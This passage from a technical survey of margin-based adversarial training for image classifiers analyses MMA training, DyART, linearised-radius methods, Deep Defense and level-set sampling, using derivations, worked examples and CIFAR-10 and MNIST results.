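2. If the perturbed image is still on the correct side of the boundary, look for a crossing further out in the same direction, up to a maximum size. If it is on the wrong side, look between the original image and the perturbed one.
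3. Halve the interval repeatedly to close in on the crossing.
4. Return the perturbation of that length, and store the length for the next visit.

Bisection needs only forward passes, and ten halvings shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original width. With ten PGD steps and ten halvings, the search takes 20 forward and 10 backward passes per image.

Bisection corrects the length of the perturbation but not its direction, which depends on the budget PGD started with. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the input was the origin, the logit margin at $(u,v)$ was $2-u-v^2$, and the nearest boundary points were at distance 1.323. Within a budget of 0.4, the lowest margin is at $(0.4,0)$, so a perfect PGD attack returns the direction $(1,0)$. Bisection along it ends at $(2,0)$, which overestimates the radius by 51%.

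Storing the size corrects this error over later visits. If the weights hardly change, the next search runs PGD with a budget of 2. The lowest margin is now at $(0.5,\pm1.94)$, and bisection in that direction gives a distance of 1.333. The following visit starts from 1.333 and gives 1.323, which is correct to three decimals. In general, when the budget equals the radius, the perturbation with the lowest margin reaches the nearest boundary point, so a perfect PGD attack with an accurate size finds an accurate direction.

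In practice, PGD can settle on the wrong part of the boundary even with the stored size. Bisection is also reliable only if the straight line out of the image crosses the boundary once. If the line enters a misclassified region, leaves it and enters another, the search may return the further crossing. Ding and colleagues say that another attack, such as DDN, could replace AN-PGD.

### The loss in a training step

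After the search, each batch contains misclassified images, correctly classified images within the cap, and correctly classified images beyond it. Ding and colleagues set $\beta=1$ and replace the hinge loss by the cross-entropy at the point the search found. They also add a clean loss, which is ordinary cross-entropy on every unperturbed image:

$$\frac13\sum_{i}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\frac23\Big[\sum_{i\in S^+,\;r_i<d_{\max}}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i^*,y_i)+\sum_{j\in S^-}L(\theta,x_j,y_j)\Big].$$

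A misclassified image thus has a total weight of 1 on its unperturbed version. A correctly classified image whose margin is within the cap has a weight of 1/3 on its unperturbed version and 2/3 on its boundary point. If its margin exceeds the cap, it has only the weight of 1/3 on its unperturbed version.

Ding and colleagues added the clean loss because of a side effect of training at the boundary. For an image the network already classifies correctly, the bracketed loss requires only a distant boundary, not a confident prediction. The network can achieve this with scores that barely change between the image and the boundary, which makes the loss surface around the image nearly flat. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so it finds less effective perturbations on such a surface, and the search then overestimates the radius. Lowering the loss at the image itself restores a slope between the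 image and the boundary.

For most correctly classified images, the clean loss is a small correction to the boundary term. By the gradient formula for cross-entropy, the boundary term pushes the soft logit margin up with a coefficient of $\frac23\times\frac12=\frac13$. If the network assigns 90% probability to the true class of the unperturbed image, the clean term has a coefficient of $\frac13\times0.1\approx0.03$ at that image, about a tenth as much.

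### What the update does to the radius

According to the paper's abstract, one can maximise the radius by minimising the adversarial loss at the smallest successful perturbation. This objective is constant if we read it literally as a bi-level problem. The derivation below combines the definitions of MMA training with the radius gradient from "How the radius changes when the weights change".

On the soft boundary, $\tilde m=0$ and the true class has as much probability as all the other classes combined, so $p_y=1/2$ and the cross-entropy is $\log 2\approx0.69$. The cross-entropy has this value for every example and any weights, so differentiating exactly through the inner search would give this term a zero gradient, and it would never update the weights.

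MMA training makes progress because it holds the perturbed image fixed while it computes the weight gradient, as PGD training does. Writing $\hat x$ for the nearest soft boundary point, the descent direction is

$$-\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\hat x,y)\Big|_{\hat x\text{ fixed}}=\tfrac12\,\nabla_\theta\tilde m(\hat x,y;\theta)=\tfrac12\,\big\|\nabla_x\tilde m(\hat x,y;\theta)\big\|_q\;\nabla_\theta\, r_{\text{soft}}(x,y;\theta).$$

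For a single example, this is the direction in which the soft radius grows fastest. Only the length differs, because MMA training does not divide by the norm of the input-gradient. Xu and colleagues make the same criticism, that MMA training treats the coefficient in front of the gradient as a constant and so does not properly follow the gradient of the radius.

A different learning rate would make up for the missing factor if there were only one example, but in a batch the factor differs from image to image, so no single learning rate can correct it. An image whose input gradient has norm 5 at the boundary counts 25 times as much as one whose norm is 0.2, even if the same change in the weights would move both boundaries equally far.

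The batch update can even reduce the mean radius. Suppose a batch has two images, with input-gradient norms of 1 and 5, and raising some weight by one unit would increase the first image's radius by 3 and reduce the second's by 1. The mean radius would grow by 1, so the weight should go up. MMA training multiplies each change by the image's input-gradient norm, which gives $\frac12(1\times3-5\times1)=-1$, so it lowers the weight.

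Images whose margin is almost flat at the boundary can dominate a batch under the exact gradient, but because of the omission they get little weight in the MMA update. This probably makes training steadier, though it neglects images whose boundary would be easy to move.

It is hard to tell how much the missing factor reduces robustness in practice. Xu and colleagues trained a network with a variant of Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, a method inspired by MMA training according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025). The variant used the exact gradient of the soft radius and gave equal weight to every image below a cap. The network reached a robust accuracy of 49.65% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, against 38.61% for MMA training on the same architecture. However, the two runs also differed in the cap, the inner search and the balance between the clean and robust losses, so the 11-point gap does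 not isolate the effect of the factor.

### Fixed-budget training as a bound on the radius

Ding and colleagues also used the radius to explain what fixed-budget training does. In Theorem 3.1, they take the negative logit margin as the loss and consider a weight update that reduces the worst loss within the budget $\epsilon$ for some example.

Let $\mu$ be the lowest logit margin that any perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$ could produce before the update, and let $r_\mu$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that lowers the margin to $\mu$. The ordinary radius is $r_0$. Before the update, $r_\mu\le\epsilon$ by definition. After a successful update, no perturbation within the budget lowers the margin to $\mu$, so $r_\mu>\epsilon$. Fixed-budget training has therefore increased $r_\mu$, but what this implies about $r_0$ depends on the sign of $\mu$.

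If the budget is smaller than the radius, no allowed perturbation causes an error and $\mu$ is positive. Any perturbation that brings the margin to zero also brings it below $\mu$, so $r_\mu$ is a lower bound on the radius, and training raises this bound. If the budget is larger than the radius, $\mu$ is negative and $r_\mu$ is an upper bound, which training also raises. $\mu$ is zero only when the budget equals the radius, and then a successful update must increase the radius itself.

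Raising an upper bound on the radius does not guarantee that the radius itself increases. Suppose the lowest logit margin at distance $t$ from an image is $3-t$, which gives a radius of 3, and the budget is 8. The worst margin within the budget is then $-5$. An update that changes the curve to $1-t/2$ raises the worst margin to $-3$, which improves the fixed-budget objective, but it reduces the radius from 3 to 2. The update flattened the scores, which made large perturbations less harmful but small ones more harmful.

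A lower bound can also rise while the radius falls. With a budget of 1, an update that changes the margin from $3-t$ to $4-1.5t$ raises the worst margin from 2 to 2.5 but shortens the radius from 3 to about 2.67. Here, however, the radius cannot fall below 1, because the worst margin within the budget is still positive after the update.

The theorem suggests setting each example's budget to its own radius, which MMA training does approximately. The theorem may also explain why training with a large budget can fail. Early in training most radii are close to zero, so a large budget exceeds nearly all of them, and an update can succeed without making any image more robust. Starting with a small budget and increasing it as the radii grow should avoid this problem.

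The argument may not hold in real training because it assumes that the update reduces the example's true worst loss. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and a batch update may help some images while hurting others. The theorem also does not establish how large the budget must be before training breaks down.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations. For CIFAR-10 they trained a wide residual network with 28 layers and a width factor of 4. They named each model after its training method and its cap or budget, so MMA-32 has an $\ell_\infty$ cap of 32/255 and PGD-8 has a fixed budget of 8/255. In PGDLS models, the budget grows linearly from zero to the stated size during training.

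They attacked each network with white-box attacks, which ran PGD on the network's own gradients, and transfer attacks, which reused adversarial examples computed on other trained networks. An image counted as robust only if the network withstood both.

The table gives their accuracies in per cent at several budgets, which are in units of 1/255. The last column gives an estimate of the mean radius capped at 32. This mean is the area under the robust accuracy curve, estimated by joining the accuracies at budgets 0, 4, 8, ..., 32 with straight lines.

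| Training | Clean | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | Mean radius, capped at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-12 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 11.45 | 1.43 | 7.9 |
| MMA-32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 4.77 | 8.9 |
| PGD-8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 | 8.1 |
| PGD-16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 | 8.8 |
| PGD-24 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.69 | 3.2 |
| PGDLS-24 | 58.36 | 49.05 | 41.13 | 23.76 | 9.66 | 8.3 |
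| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 18.23 | 3.57 | 9.3 |

PGD-24's accuracy collapsed to about 10% at every budget, the rate of random guessing with ten classes. PGDLS-24, which increases its budget gradually to the same final value, reached 58.36% on clean images and 41.13% at a budget of 8. The theorem suggests this outcome, although a gradual start might help for other reasons, such as letting the network learn useful features before the attack becomes strong. PGD-16 did not collapse, even though it had no gradual start and its budget must also have exceeded most radii at first.

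MMA-32 and PGD-8 have almost the same accuracy on clean images and at a budget of 8. MMA-32 does better at larger budgets. At 16, its robust accuracy is 18.91%, compared with 12.33% for PGD-8. PGD-16 does better still at that budget, but its clean accuracy is more than 15 points lower. MMA training is meant to increase the capped mean radius, and on this measure MMA-32 is clearly ahead of PGD-8 and about equal to PGD-16.

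The cap was also much easier to choose than a fixed budget. Raising the cap from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points, whereas raising a fixed budget from 8 to 16 lowered it by 16 points. A large cap does little harm because an image whose radius is 5 gets a perturbation of size 5 under either cap, while a large fixed budget exposes every image to a large perturbation from the first step.

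TRADES did better than MMA training at the usual budget of 8/255. It is a fixed-budget method that adds a penalty to the clean loss when the network's output on the perturbed image differs from its output on the original. Its robust accuracy was 52.92%, nearly 6 points above MMA-32, with slightly higher clean accuracy and a larger capped mean radius. MMA-32 was ahead only at 16/255 and above, and only narrowly. TRADES may have benefited somewhat from its larger network, which had 34 layers and a width factor of 10. Even so, the results don't suggest that giving each image its own budget helps more than using a better loss with a shared budget.

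The $\ell_2$ experiments by Ding and colleagues show the effect of individual budgets more directly. The radius was below 0.05 for 20.4% of images after MMA training with a cap of 3.0, and for 37.8% after PGD training with a budget of 2.5. These images are either misclassified or so close to the boundary that almost any attack succeeds.

Yet the PGD network had the larger mean radius, 1.19 against 1.09. Its gains were on images that were already easy to protect. These gains raise the plain mean, so the network with the higher mean is arguably the worse one here.

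The attacks may have been too weak to give reliable figures. MMA-32 had a robust accuracy of 50.20% at 8/255 under white-box attacks alone, and adding transfer attacks lowered it to 47.18%. So on about 3% of the test images, a perturbation made for another network succeeded where PGD on the network's own gradients had failed. The inner search of MMA training also uses PGD, so it probably misses such perturbations and overestimates some radii during training, despite the clean loss. A stronger attack by Croce and Hein later lowered the same network's robust accuracy to 41.74%.

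## Dynamics-Aware Robust Training

Each weight update in Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training combines many images, so an update that moves the boundary away from one image can move it towards another. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens in ordinary fixed-budget training and designed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) to make it rarer. An earlier version, *Everyone Matters*, appeared at a workshop in 2022, when the method was called Dyna-CAT. The full paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023.

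### The speed of the boundary

The speed of the decision boundary relative to an image is the rate at which the image's robustness radius changes during training. A positive speed means that the boundary is moving away from the image, and a negative speed means that it is getting closer. In words, the formula is

$$\text{speed}=\frac{\text{rate at which training raises the logit margin at the nearest boundary point}}{\text{slope of the logit margin at that point}}.$$

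The slope is the dual norm of the input-gradient, and the section "How the radius changes when the weights change" derives the formula.

The logit margin at the image does not appear, and it can change in the opposite direction from the radius. In the linear example from that section, the weights are $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$, the input is $(3,4)$, and the nearest boundary point under the $\ell_2$ norm is $(0.6,0.8)$. Suppose an update raises both entries of $w$ by 0.1 and lowers $b$ by 0.2. The logit margin at the input rises from 20 to 20.5. But the margin at the old boundary point falls by 0.06, and dividing by the slope of 5 gives a predicted decrease of 0.012 in the radius. The actual radius falls from 4 to 3.988.

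### One step of fixed-budget training

Xu and colleagues applied this measurement to a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They started from two networks, one trained only on clean images and one partway through adversarial training. Both used group normalisation instead of the more usual batch normalisation, because batch normalisation gives a network different decision boundaries in training and evaluation.

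They trained each network for one more step with a fixed budget of 8/255, and calculated the speed of the boundary relative to the correctly classified images in the same batch. Among the images with a radius below 8/255, the radius shrank for 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other. The step should have protected these images, since it used their own adversarial examples and the budget was large enough to make each of them misclassified.

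A random weight update would shrink about half the radii, because reversing an update reverses every speed. Fixed-budget training does much better, but it still moves the boundary toward nearly three in ten vulnerable images.

Errors in the search for the nearest boundary points probably do not account for the result. After 100 search iterations, about 85% of the $\ell_\infty$ points passed Xu and colleagues' optimality tests. If the failure rate is similar among vulnerable images, nearly 14% of the images would still be losing radius even if every failed point had been wrongly counted as losing radius.

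The speed formula shows where negative speeds can come from. If the weights follow the negative gradient of the fixed-budget loss, averaged over a batch of $n$ images, the radius of image $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta r_i\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_j+\delta_j,y_j).$$

The terms with $j\neq i$ are the effects of the other images in the batch, and a negative sum of these terms is a true conflict between images. The term with $j=i$ is the effect of the image's own adversarial example, which can also be negative. For a vulnerable image, the perturbation of size 8/255 usually lies well past the boundary, and reducing the loss there does not necessarily raise the logit margin at the nearest boundary point. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *ExGrad* that an update can reduce the loss and still lower the logit margin of some adversarial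 examples. The experiment by Xu and colleagues combines both effects, so the 29% does not purely measure conflict between images.

Network size doesn't force such conflicts within a batch. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and a typical batch has a few hundred images at most, so the gradients of their radii are almost certainly linearly independent. A very small step in some direction in weight space then increases every radius in the batch. That direction may still be a bad choice, because it could require large weight changes or shrink the radii of images outside the batch. *Everyone Matters* attributes its method's better overall robustness to fairer treatment of individual images under limited model capacity, an explanation that is more plausible for the whole training set than for one batch.

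*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) studies a different conflict, between the gradient of the clean loss, $g_c$, and the gradient of the adversarial loss, $g_a$. It measures this conflict as $\|g_c\|_2\,\|g_a\|_2\,(1-\cos(g_c,g_a))$ and reports that it grows with the perturbation budget. Dropping the clean loss would remove this conflict, but adversarial examples of different images could still move the decision boundary in opposite directions.

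### A cost that favours small radii

DyART trains on the radius through a cost that decreases exponentially up to a cut-off $r_0$:

$$h(r)=\begin{cases}\frac1\alpha\,e^{-\alpha r} & \text{if } r<r_0,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } r\ge r_0.\end{cases}$$

The cut-off works like the cap in MMA training. Below it, the gradient of the cost is

$$\nabla_\theta h(r)=-\,e^{-\alpha r}\;\frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x,y;\theta)}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x,y;\theta)\|_q},$$

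where $\hat x$ is the nearest boundary point. The fraction is the exact gradient of the radius, including the division by the slope that MMA training leaves out. The factor $e^{-\alpha r}$ comes from the slope of the cost and serves as the image's weight in the update. Because the cost is convex, its slope is steepest at small radii, so the most vulnerable images have the largest weights.

These weights set the trade-off when one radius can grow only if another shrinks. Suppose a small update increases a radius of 2/255 and decreases a radius of 14/255. A linear cost falls only if the first radius gains more than the second loses. The exponential cost falls as long as the second loses less than $e^{\alpha\times 12/255}$ times what the first gains.

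The strength of this preference depends on $\alpha$. Xu and colleagues use $\alpha=3$. *Does simple trump complex?*, which retrained DyART with their settings, gives a cut-off of 16/255. If $\alpha$ applies to radii on the same 0-to-1 pixel scale as the cut-off, the permitted loss in the example is only 1.15 times the gain. The weight falls from 1 at a radius of zero to 0.83 just below the cut-off, which is close to equal weighting. The steeper cost function in the earlier example, $e^{-r/4}$ with $r$ in units of 1/255, corresponds to $\alpha\approx 64$ and would permit a loss of up to 20 times the gain.

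Setting $\alpha=0$ gives every image below the cut-off the same weight. When Xu and colleagues tried this, robust accuracy at 8/255 was nearly the same as with the exponential cost function. A small difference is expected because that function's weights range only from 0.83 to 1.

*Does simple trump complex?* concludes that penalising small radii more heavily is very beneficial. It added the exponential cost to an older method that used a hinge loss, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that weights the radius term relative to the clean loss. With $\lambda$ unchanged at 25, robust accuracy under APGD fell from 27.64% to 26.78%. It rose to 49.26% only when $\lambda$ was also increased to 1,000. The study did not try the hinge loss with a coefficient that large, so the larger coefficient may be responsible for the whole gain. The network trained with the larger coefficient also had almost no robustness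 to the full AutoAttack.

### The soft boundary and its temperature

To find the nearest boundary point, DyART uses FAB, but it replaces the separate boundaries with each rival class by one soft boundary, where the following soft logit margin is zero:

$$\tilde m_\beta(x,y;\theta)=z_y(x;\theta)-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\beta z_j(x;\theta)}.$$

The temperature parameter $\beta$ controls how closely the log-sum-exp follows the highest rival score. MMA training uses the same expression with $\beta=1$, and DyART uses $\beta=5$.

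As in MMA training, the soft logit margin is never larger than the true one. The gap is widest when all $K-1$ rivals tie. The sum is then $K-1$ times its largest term, which adds $\log(K-1)/\beta$ to the highest rival score. Therefore

$$m-\frac{\log(K-1)}{\beta}\;\le\;\tilde m_\beta\;\le\;m.$$

At a point on the soft boundary, $\tilde m_\beta=0$, so the true logit margin $m$ lies between 0 and $\log(K-1)/\beta$. The classifier is still correct or tied there, so the soft radius cannot exceed the true radius.

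With ten classes, the largest possible logit margin on the soft boundary is about 2.2 for $\beta=1$ and 0.44 for $\beta=5$. If the logit margin falls by 0.4 for every 1/255 of $\ell_\infty$ distance, the soft boundary could be up to 5.5/255 closer than the true boundary with $\beta=1$, but only 1.1/255 closer with $\beta=5$. In the three-class example from the previous section, with scores of 2, 1.5 and 1.5, $\beta=1$ put a correctly classified input on the wrong side of the soft boundary. With $\beta=5$, the soft logit margin is $2-1.5-\frac{\log 2}{5}\approx0.36$, so the input is on the correct side.

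A very large $\beta$ would bring back the problem that the soft boundary solves, because the gradient of $\tilde m_\beta$ mixes the gradients of the rival scores, and the mixture switches more abruptly from one rival to another as $\beta$ grows. The largest possible logit margin on the soft boundary increases with the number of classes, and with 200 classes and $\beta=5$ it is 1.06.

The gap depends on the scale of the scores because DyART softens a maximum of scores. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) avoids this dependence by softening a minimum of distances. It trains only a linear final layer, where the distance to the boundary with each rival class has a closed form, the difference in scores divided by the norm of the difference in weights. The soft minimum is at most $\tau\log(K-1)$ below the true distance, where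 $\tau$ corresponds to $1/\beta$, and rescaling the scores does not change it. No such closed form exists for distances in the input space of a deep network, so DyART cannot use this approach directly.

The soft boundary makes the search practical with many classes. In each iteration, standard FAB takes a separate backward pass for every rival class, whereas DyART needs the gradient of only one function, $\tilde m_\beta$. This function depends on all the scores, but one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute its gradient. A 20-iteration search therefore takes 20 backward passes for any number of classes, while standard FAB would take 3,980 with 200 classes.

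The soft radius is at most the true radius, but a search that stops early can overestimate the soft radius. The radius used in training is therefore not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound on the true radius.

### The full training loss

DyART adds the cost on the soft radius to the ordinary cross-entropy on clean images. For a batch of $n$ images, of which the network classifies $m^+$ correctly, *Does simple trump complex?* gives the loss in the form

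$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{m^+}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}h\big(r_{\text{soft}}(x_i,y_i;\theta)\big),$$

with $\lambda=1{,}000$ in its reproduction. One training step works as follows:

1. Compute the cross-entropy on all clean images in the batch.
2. For each correctly classified image, run 20 iterations of FAB towards the soft boundary, and record the point it finds and its distance.
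3. Ignore the distances beyond the cut-off. For the others, compute the weight $e^{-\alpha r}$ and divide it by the slope of $\tilde m_\beta$ at the boundary point.
4. Hold the points and these coefficients fixed, compute the gradients of $\tilde m_\beta$ at the points with respect to the weights, and combine them with the gradient of the cross-entropy.

Division by the slope makes the gradient of the radius small, which offsets much of the coefficient of 1,000. If the logit margin again falls by 0.4 per 1/255, the slope is 102 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. An image with a radius of 8/255 then has a coefficient of $1{,}000\times0.91/102\approx 8.9$ on its soft logit margin at the boundary. The corresponding coefficient in the clean loss is at most 1, so the radius term still dominates for vulnerable images.

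Misclassified images contribute only to the cross-entropy. At the start of training the network misclassifies most of the batch, so few images would contribute to the radius term. DyART therefore begins with a burn-in period of ordinary training on clean images, and adds the radius term once the network classifies enough of them correctly.

### What a single step can show

Xu and colleagues repeated their diagnostic experiment with DyART, starting again from the network trained on clean images. A step of DyART reduced the radius of 15.3% of the most vulnerable points, compared with 29.2% for a step of fixed-budget training.

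The exponential cost can explain very little of this improvement. With $\alpha=3$, the weights of images with radii below 8/255 all lie between 0.91 and 1. The exact gradient is a more likely explanation. Leaving out the clean loss, the speed under DyART is

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=\frac{\lambda}{m^+}\sum_{j}e^{-\alpha r_j}\,\nabla_\theta r_i\cdot\nabla_\theta r_j,$$

where the radii are soft radii and the sum runs over the correctly classified images within the cut-off. The image's own term is $e^{-\alpha r_i}\|\nabla_\theta r_i\|_2^2$, which is never negative. Only the other images and the clean loss can shrink its soft radius, whereas in fixed-budget training the image's own adversarial example can do so too. DyART could therefore halve the share of shrinking radii without reducing the conflict between images at all. Taking steps on one image at a time and measuring that image's speed would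 show how much of the 29.2% comes from the image's own adversarial example.

The share of negative speeds also ignores their size. Suppose one update shrinks 29% of the radii by 0.01 each, another shrinks 15% by 1 each, and both increase the remaining radii by 0.1. The first update raises the mean radius by 0.068, while the second lowers it by 0.065 even though it shrinks fewer radii.

An image that loses radius in one step can regain it in the next, when the batch and the weights are different, so negative speeds in one step do not mean that radii shrink over a training run. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compared networks after training and found that adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary and makes the boundary less curved. The conflicting movement therefore slows or limits the growth of radii but does not prevent it.

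Xu and colleagues also tracked the share of negative speeds over whole training runs, which guards against an unrepresentative starting network. But these shares do not determine the final radii. Summing the speeds would give the total change in radius only if the nearest boundary point moved smoothly, and it can jump to another part of the boundary at any step. The measurements were also made on training images, so they do not show whether the gains carry over to test images.

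Results from *ExGrad* suggest that choosing updates by their immediate effect can be misleading. For each batch, ExGrad tries small temporary steps along three gradients, computed from clean images, from adversarial images, and from adversarial images with slightly perturbed weights. It measures how each step changes the logit margins of the current adversarial examples, then combines the gradients to improve those margins. A parameter $R$ limits how far the combination may depart from a plain average. When Ye and colleagues raised $R$ from 0.8 to 1.2 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 56.51% to 59.23% under 20-step PGD but fell from 51.25% to 49.96% under AutoAttack. ExGrad uses logit margins at points found by PGD rather than radii, so DyART may not have the same weakness. But DyART also depends on a short gradient-based search, and an update that looks good at the points the search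 finds may leave closer errors elsewhere.

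## Replacing the radius with an approximation or a guaranteed lower bound

Dynamics-Aware Robust Training runs 20 search iterations for every correctly classified image in a batch, and the quality of its gradient depends on the quality of the boundary point the search returns. Other methods replace the lower-level problem with an expression that software can compute and differentiate like the rest of the network.

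An expression that replaces the radius rarely equals it. If the expression can exceed the true radius, training may raise it without making an attack any harder. A guaranteed lower bound ensures that no successful perturbation is smaller than the bound, but raising it may reduce accuracy more than raising the radius itself would.

### The linearised radius

The simplest replacement is DeepFool's first estimate of the distance, which treats the network as linear around the unperturbed image. If $g=\nabla_x m(x,y;\theta)$ is the input-gradient there, the estimate is

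$$r_{\text{lin}}(x,y;\theta)=\frac{m(x,y;\theta)}{\|\nabla_x m(x,y;\theta)\|_q}.$$

With several rival classes, one takes the smallest of their ratios.

In *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning* (2017), Matyasko and Chau objected that a model trained on adversarial examples fails to account for changes in the adversary. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues proposed maximising a first-order estimate, computed at the clean image, of the distance to the decision boundary. Xu and colleagues call that method inaccurate, and computationally prohibitive because it requires the classifier's Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives.

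The second derivatives come from the denominator. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, the gradient of the estimate is

$$\nabla_\theta r_{\text{lin}}=\frac{\nabla_\theta m}{\|g\|_2}-\frac{m}{\|g\|_2^2}\,\nabla_\theta\|g\|_2 .$$

The last factor is a second derivative, taken first with respect to the input and then with respect to the weights. The exact radius gradient avoids this factor because it is evaluated at the nearest boundary point, where $m=0$ and the second term vanishes.

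Leaving out the second term gives the wrong gradient at the clean image. In the linear example with $w=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and $x=(3,4)$, the logit margin is 20 and the first term gives a gradient in $w$ of $(0.6,0.8)$. The second term subtracts $(0.48,0.64)$, leaving the correct $(0.12,0.16)$. With the first term alone, increasing all the parameters by 1% would seem to raise the radius by 0.04, although the boundary would not move. Training would keep scaling up the scores as a result.

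"Prohibitive" may be too strong, because automatic differentiation can compute the second term with one extra backward pass through the calculation of $g$, without building the full matrix. The amount of computation still grows with the number of rival classes whose gradients the method uses.

Accuracy is the more serious problem. Suppose the input is a single number and the logit margin is $1-x^2$, so that errors begin at $x=1$ and $x=-1$. At $x=0.1$ the margin is 0.99 and the slope is $-0.2$, so the estimate is $0.99/0.2=4.95$, while the true distance is 0.9. At $x=0$ the slope is zero and the estimate is infinite.

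The linearised radius can also be too small. For the margin $x^2-1$ at $x=2$, the estimate is $3/4$ but the true distance is 1, because the slope flattens on the way to the boundary. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true radius.

Overestimates do more harm in training, because flattening the logit margin around the training images can raise the estimate. Changing the margin from $1-x^2$ to $1-x^4$ leaves the errors where they were, but raises the estimate at $x=0.1$ from 4.95 to about 250. The true radius there is 0.9 in both cases. Under a cap of 3, the example would already drop out of the objective at an estimate of 4.95.

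### Differentiating through DeepFool

DeepFool repeats the linear estimate from each new point until the prediction changes. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) trains on the size of the perturbation DeepFool finds. This method still needs a short search, but it writes the steps as one long formula that the upper level can differentiate.

For a two-class network with score $f$, each DeepFool step is

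$$\delta^{(i)}=-\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla_x f(x_i),\qquad x_{i+1}=x_i+\delta^{(i)}.$$

Yan and colleagues compute $\nabla_x f$ with a "reverse" network that applies the same weights in the opposite order and switches off the ReLU units that were off on the forward pass. Each step in computing the perturbation is a forward network followed by a reverse one. Several steps form a chain of networks with shared weights, and ordinary backpropagation through the chain gives the derivative of the final perturbation. Like differentiating the linearised radius, this requires mixed second derivatives, because every step contains an input-gradient.

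Much of the work of backpropagating through DeepFool is unnecessary if DeepFool ends exactly at the nearest boundary point, because the derivative then reduces to the exact gradient of the radius, which needs no second derivatives. If DeepFool ends at another boundary point, backpropagation gives the correct gradient of the distance to that point, but that distance is not the radius.

A successful DeepFool perturbation is at least as large as the radius, so any error in the surrogate is an overestimate. The extra steps help only when the first one doesn't reach a misclassified point. In the $1-x^2$ example, DeepFool moves from 0.1 to 5.05, finds an error there and stops, so it also returns 4.95.

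The training objective uses the perturbation size relative to the size of the image, $\rho=\|\delta\|_2/\|x\|_2$:

$$\sum_{i}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\in S^+}e^{-c\,\rho_i}+\lambda\sum_{j\in S^-}e^{\,d\,\rho_j}.$$

The loss falls as the perturbation grows for the correctly classified images in $S^+$, and as it shrinks for the misclassified images in $S^-$, because a misclassified image with a small perturbation is close to being classified correctly. The misclassified images have a robustness radius of zero and would otherwise contribute only through the cross-entropy $L$.

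Yan and colleagues chose the exponential cost after trying a linear one. With the linear cost, a few extremely robust images dominated the sum, training neglected vulnerable ones, and the researchers found it hard to balance robustness against accuracy. A plain mean radius has the same weakness as the linear cost.

The experiments used fine-tuning on existing networks. The table gives mean $\ell_2$ perturbation sizes before and after fine-tuning, measured with DeepFool and with the Carlini and Wagner attack. It also gives accuracy under a PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

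| Network | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.81 → 1.64 | 0.84 → 1.58 | 1.2% → 33.2% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.48 → 2.05 | 1.40 → 1.84 | 26.2% → 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.18 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.47 | 21.3% → 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 34.4% → 51.1% |

Clean accuracy rose on all four networks. On the small CIFAR-10 network, for example, it rose from 79.74% to 81.70%. On ImageNet, a single epoch of fine-tuning multiplied the relative perturbation size of a ResNet-18 by about 1.5 and left its accuracy at 69.7%.

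On every network in the table, the relative gain is smaller under Carlini and Wagner's attack than under DeepFool, the attack used in training. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the mean perturbation doubles under DeepFool but grows by 62% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. So part of the measured gain is probably specific to DeepFool, though most of it is not.

The results are weak evidence of how Deep Defense would compare with standard adversarial training. The adversarial-training baseline in the main comparison used a fixed set of DeepFool examples, whereas PGD training generates new adversarial examples for each update. The CIFAR-10 test was also mild, since its perturbation budget of 0.01 is about a third of the now usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

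A later paper on the same idea, *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019), is concerned largely with how well networks generalise to unseen data.

### Sampling the decision boundary

A level set of a network is the set of inputs that give a particular output, and the decision boundary is the level set $m=0$. In *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) sample points on level sets and connect their positions to the weights by adding a single fixed linear layer to the network, so that a loss can move the points.

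For a point $p_0$ on the decision boundary with input-gradient $g_0$, one such layer is

$$p(\theta)=p_0-\frac{g_0}{\|g_0\|_2^2}\;m(p_0,y;\theta),$$

with $p_0$ and $g_0$ held constant. At the current weights $m(p_0,y;\theta)=0$, so $p(\theta)$ is just $p_0$. After a small change in the weights, the second term moves the point by as much as it takes to bring the logit margin back to zero, to first order. A loss on the distance $\|p(\theta)-x\|_2$ can then push the sampled point away from the image, and because $g_0$ is constant, no second derivatives appear. If $p_0$ is the nearest boundary point, this gives the exact gradient of the $\ell_2$ radius.

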